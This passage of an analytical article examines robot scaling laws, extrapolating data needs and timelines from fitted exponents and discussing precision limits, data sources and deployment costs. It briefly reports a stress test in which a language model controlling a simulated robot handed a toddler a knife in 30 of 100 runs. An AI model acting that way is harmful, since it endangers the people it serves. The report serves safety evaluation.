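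The size of the improvement in real-world success is harder to infer from prediction error. In Xiaomi's experiments, prediction error varied less across the three model sizes than across dataset sizes, and the team concluded that data was the main bottleneck. But real-world success rose by 18 points from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 22 points from the smallest dataset to the largest.

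Error can fail to predict which training method or backbone will perform better on the robot. Lin and colleagues found that LoRA gave a lower error than retraining the whole image network (0.0049 against 0.0060), but a much lower score on the robot (0.72 against 0.90). Yu and colleagues had a robot plug a phone charger into a power strip. Their 2-billion- and 552-billion-parameter backbones had almost equal errors (0.0095 and 0.0094), but the first succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts and the second in 9. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by this much about 6% of the time. π0.5, a smaller model pretrained on a large amount of robot data, succeeded in 8.

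One reason is that the error is averaged over the whole movement, while a few moments often decide the outcome. All the charger failures near the usual starting position happened during insertion, after the robot had picked up the charger and passed it from one hand to the other. Another reason is that the error is measured on situations from human demonstrations, whereas a working robot must also handle the results of its own mistakes.

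A customer therefore cannot convert Generalist AI's fitted law directly into a success rate. They would also need a curve linking prediction error to success on the particular task, and they could only get it by running real trials.

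## What the exponents imply for forecasts of robotics and physical automation

Sartor and Thompson expect more data and compute to improve robots considerably, since robots still perform moderately or poorly on most tasks, but they warn that very high reliability will be expensive. Factories and homes often need success rates above 99%. The median best result in the 424 studies they collected, including those with only two data points, was 70%.

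Sartor and Thompson state that they set out to describe how models generally improve under the conditions of each study, not to predict how well a model will perform with given inputs. Yet their paper lists predictions about future models among the benefits of the work, and anyone with an exponent and a growth rate for data can calculate a date for reaching a given level of performance. The extrapolations below are not theirs, and they show how much that date depends on the forecaster's assumptions.

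### From 30% failures to 1%

Suppose a robot fails in 30% of its attempts and its developers want it to fail in 1%. If the offset is zero, the failure rate has to fall by a factor of 30. At the median exponent for data, 0.217, that takes about 6.4 million times as much data (30^(1/0.217)). The table gives the result for four exponents and three rates of growth. The two steepest exponents are the ends of the range that Lin and colleagues published.

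| Exponent | Increase in data | Years if data grows tenfold a year | Years if fourfold | Years if twofold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.217 (median) | 6.4 million times | 6.8 | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| −0.276 (mean) | 225,000 times | 5.4 | 8.9 | 17.8 |
| −0.446 (Lin, shallowest) | 2,050 times | 3.3 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| −0.844 (Lin, steepest) | 56 times | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.8 |

Training datasets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is about fourfold growth a year, according to Epoch AI research cited in *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026).

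The waits range from under 2 years to almost 23. Slowing growth from tenfold to twofold makes the wait 3.3 times as long at any exponent, and moving from the steepest exponent in the table to the median makes it 3.9 times as long. Using the median instead of the mean of the same 131 fits changes the data requirement by a factor of 28.

At the median exponent, raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% takes 40,000 times as much data, which adds 4.6 years if the data grows tenfold each year and 15 years if it doubles each year.

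The multiples also depend on the assumption of a zero offset. If 0.5% of attempts would fail however much data the developers added, the multiple at the mean exponent would rise from 225,000 to 2.6 million. Few robot studies run enough trials to detect an offset that small. But most of the fits have negative offsets, so the first two rows may overstate the data required.

A forecaster who uses Lin's exponents has to assume that the variety of objects and places will grow at the chosen rate, not only the number of recordings.

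*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) plotted published predictions for household or general-purpose robots and found that they have so far proved overoptimistic. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 a South Korean minister expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020. Neither had a robot scaling law to work from. Forecasts based on one would at least have assumptions that others could check, but the table shows that they could still give very different dates.

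### Tasks that need precision

The exponent also depends on how accurate the robot has to be. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to insert a square peg into a square hole and varied the clearance between them. They fitted a separate power law, with no offset, for each clearance.

| Clearance | Exponent | Demonstrations needed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
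| 10 mm | −0.72 | 3,300 |
| 7 mm | −0.58 | 10,000 |
| 6 mm | −0.49 | 36,000 |
| 5 mm | −0.35 | 200,000 |
| 4 mm | −0.19 | 25 million |

The last column is recalculated from the fitted constants, with the paper's logarithms taken as base 2, the base that makes its two sets of constants agree. The team's training sets typically held 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so the larger numbers are extrapolations far beyond that range.

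To describe the pattern, Xu and colleagues propose a second formula:

log(N) = m / (P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations needed for a chosen success rate, P is the clearance, and m and n are fitted constants. The constant c is the limit precision, and N rises without bound as P approaches c.

In the standard set-up, c was 2.35 mm. It was 3.85 mm without the wrist camera and 1.27 mm when a different program produced the demonstrations. The original program paused at the hole to correct the peg's alignment, which made it hard for the model to infer the next action from the images. The replacement pushed the peg straight in. It succeeded only about half the time at 5 mm, compared with 98% for the original, but the team kept only its successful attempts, and the model learned more from them.

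The exact limits are uncertain. The tightest clearance tested was 4 mm, each point came from a single training run, and the team fitted the second formula to data requirements that were themselves estimated from fitted lines. All the experiments were in simulation. The change in the exponent is better supported, and the other two tasks, stacking blocks and rolling a ball at a target, showed the same pattern.

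An average exponent from mostly coarse tasks, such as picking up objects and putting them down, is therefore a poor guide to assembly work. But factories can also get precision from control methods based on a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. Engineers have long used these methods, which need no training data. A better camera may also cost less than recording a thousand times as many demonstrations.

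### Where the data could come from

Developers of language models could expand their datasets quickly because people had already written the text. Potter cites a 2024 estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, a thousand times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Robotics has no comparable public stock of data, so companies have to produce most of their own.

The traditional method is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while software records its movements and camera images. The recordings match what the robot can physically do, but every hour of recording needs a robot and an operator, who often cannot feel what the robot is touching. Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

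Hand-held grippers let people record data without a robot, but datasets still have to grow enormously to reduce failures substantially. Generalist AI increased its dataset from 270,000 hours to half a million, slightly less than a doubling. At the median exponent, a full doubling cuts the failure rate by only 14%.

Video of people doing ordinary tasks is easier to collect, but it does not record forces, and human hands differ from a robot's. *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released vision-language model pretrained on both first-person video and teleoperation data. Vedder, who wrote the article, credits this pretraining for the model's ability to control robots on basic tasks without further training.

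The amount of simulated training data can grow with the supply of computers instead of human labour, but models trained in simulation often do worse in the real world. Google DeepMind now uses its Gemini 4 Argon model to generate simulated training data from real scenes, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

Xiaomi's results allow a rough estimate of how much pretraining data a robot would need to fail only 1% of the time. Its robot failed in 25% of attempts after training on 20,000 hours of data, and the exponent was about −0.30. If that trend held, reaching 1% would take about 900 million hours, or 1,800 times Generalist AI's half a million. Recording that much by hand would take about 460,000 people working full time for a year.

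About 160,000 robots working 16 hours a day could record the same amount in a year. The supply of data could therefore jump once robots are good enough for companies to use in large numbers. But much of that data would show the same jobs in the same places, and Lin and colleagues found that such repetition soon stops helping.

### Learning from fewer demonstrations

Pretrained backbones already reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs, and some groups now add skills without retraining the model. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) give GPT-6 Astra a few successful demonstrations of a task. The model identifies the steps they share, such as grasping a container, and turns each into a reusable skill. Each time the robot uses a skill, the system recalculates the movement for the objects in front of the robot, then checks whether the step succeeded. It keeps skills that work,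 along with notes on failures and repairs.

The system succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and 92.4% on LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances. Its failure rate was 76 times as high on LIBERO-Plus, so a very high score on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence of reliability elsewhere.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used Astra to direct a physical humanoid through a library of skills for walking, picking up objects and opening drawers. In a kitchen new to the system, the robot tidied up and fetched medicine from a place it had seen earlier. The team collected no training data in that kitchen, but the skills had to exist beforehand.

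Robots can also improve with practice, as the clothes-folding robot did when people corrected it while it worked. Reinforcement learning extends this by having the robot make many attempts and adjusting the model based on which ones succeed. This reduces the need for human correction, but the robot must be able to fail thousands of times safely, so much of the interest is in simulation.

Robot practice and better language models complicate any forecast based on demonstrations alone, because a curve fitted to demonstrations cannot show how much either would add.

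### Whether scaling will be enough

Vedder argues that robots will follow the path of language models. Developers first trained these models to imitate ever more text, then chose the text more carefully, and then added reinforcement learning. Imitation alone left the models prone to confident guesses, because a guess often resembles the right answer more closely than an admission of ignorance. Reinforcement learning based on whether the final answer was correct made them more reliable.

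Vedder thinks robot learning is still between the first two stages, with plenty of scientific knowledge but little data. Imitation followed by human correction will not produce general and reliable robots, because people cannot correct a model for every new task. Vedder expects the solution to be a conventional physics simulation built from the real world, where the robot practises before returning to real work.

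Nie and colleagues doubt that developers should keep putting every new ability into the model's weights. They argue that a robot is reliable only in physical conditions that its training covered. Ten object positions, ten camera angles and ten levels of clutter make a thousand combinations. Whenever the robot meets a condition that its training didn't cover, its developers have to collect data, retrain the model and check that it can still do everything else. Nie and colleagues call this the "retraining tax".

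The objection has some force, but the multiplication is a worst case. A model that learns what different camera angles have in common does not need an example of every combination, and Lin's robot worked in new places after training on 32 pairs of environments and objects. The alternative Nie and colleagues propose also depends on GPT-6 Astra, itself a product of large-scale training. Their results are stronger evidence for keeping skills outside the model than against scaling.

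Xu and colleagues make the narrower objection that "data is not all you need" for precise work. When a system is near the limit of its precision, they recommend better sensors and clearer demonstrations rather than a larger dataset.

Neither Vedder nor the critics expect more demonstrations alone to be enough. They disagree about whether the remaining improvement will come mainly from further training or from engineering around the model. The calculation from 30% to 1% is a weak argument for either side because it extrapolates a method that even Vedder, who defends scaling, expects developers to supplement.

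### Reliability on one task and ability across many

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) presents as the company's most capable VLA model. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid used it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked loose metal brackets from a bin and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate.

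This is far above the 70% in the meta-analysis, but it is for one job. 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Google did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the speed of the line. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had improved performance markedly and that little of the gain was lost on the real line. At the mean exponent, cutting the failure rate from 30% to 4% would take about 1,500 times the data. Training on a single task may therefore raise reliability much faster than the averages suggest, though the starting success rate and the amount of data are unknown.

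The same model is less reliable on other tasks. It closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The previous baseline had scored 0%, 29% and 0% on these tasks. Success rates can differ even between closely related actions. Gemini Robotics 2, released a few months earlier, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, as humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports.

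*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes a broader test in which general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times, keeps the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

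Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. On the other seven tasks it succeeded in 31 of 70 episodes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Astra's overall failure rate of 39% therefore combines tasks it has mastered with tasks no model can yet do. A fall to 20% would not show whether robots had become more reliable at tasks they could already do or had learned new ones.

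Specialised robot models still have an advantage in physical skill. In an October 2026 simulation contest, four leading general models did better than specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed the specialised model Paimon on general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*.

### The cost and pace of deployment

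The success rate a business needs depends on what a failure costs. A robot that handles one part a minute handles 480 in an eight-hour shift. At a 96% success rate, it fails about 19 times. If a worker can fix each failure in two minutes, the robot needs about 38 minutes of help per shift, and one person could look after a dozen robots. If each failure stops the production line, 19 stoppages per shift may be unacceptable. At 99.9%, the robot would fail about once every two shifts.

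Failures also add up over a sequence of steps. If a kit contains ten parts and the robot places each correctly 96% of the time, about two thirds of the kits will be right.

A success rate counts a dropped bracket and an injured child as one failure each, so even 99% could be too low for household use. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues put Claude Haiku 5.5 in control of a simulated robot, it brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. They designed the scenarios to expose failures, so this is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a home.

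Running costs can also delay adoption. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests by the data company Toloka in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot. It succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection task, compared with 30% for conventional control software, but each attempt cost about $5 and the team had to adjust for the model's slow responses. At one attempt a minute, that would be $300 an hour. Larger models may reduce failures further, but they are harder to run on a robot's own computer.

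The Mercedes-Benz project is still a proof of concept, and the scaling exponents can't be used to predict how soon such projects will become routine. Cheaper computing could make a robot worth using even if its failure rate stayed the same. A shortage of humanoids or slow safety approval could hold back automation even after the failure rate fell to 0.1%.
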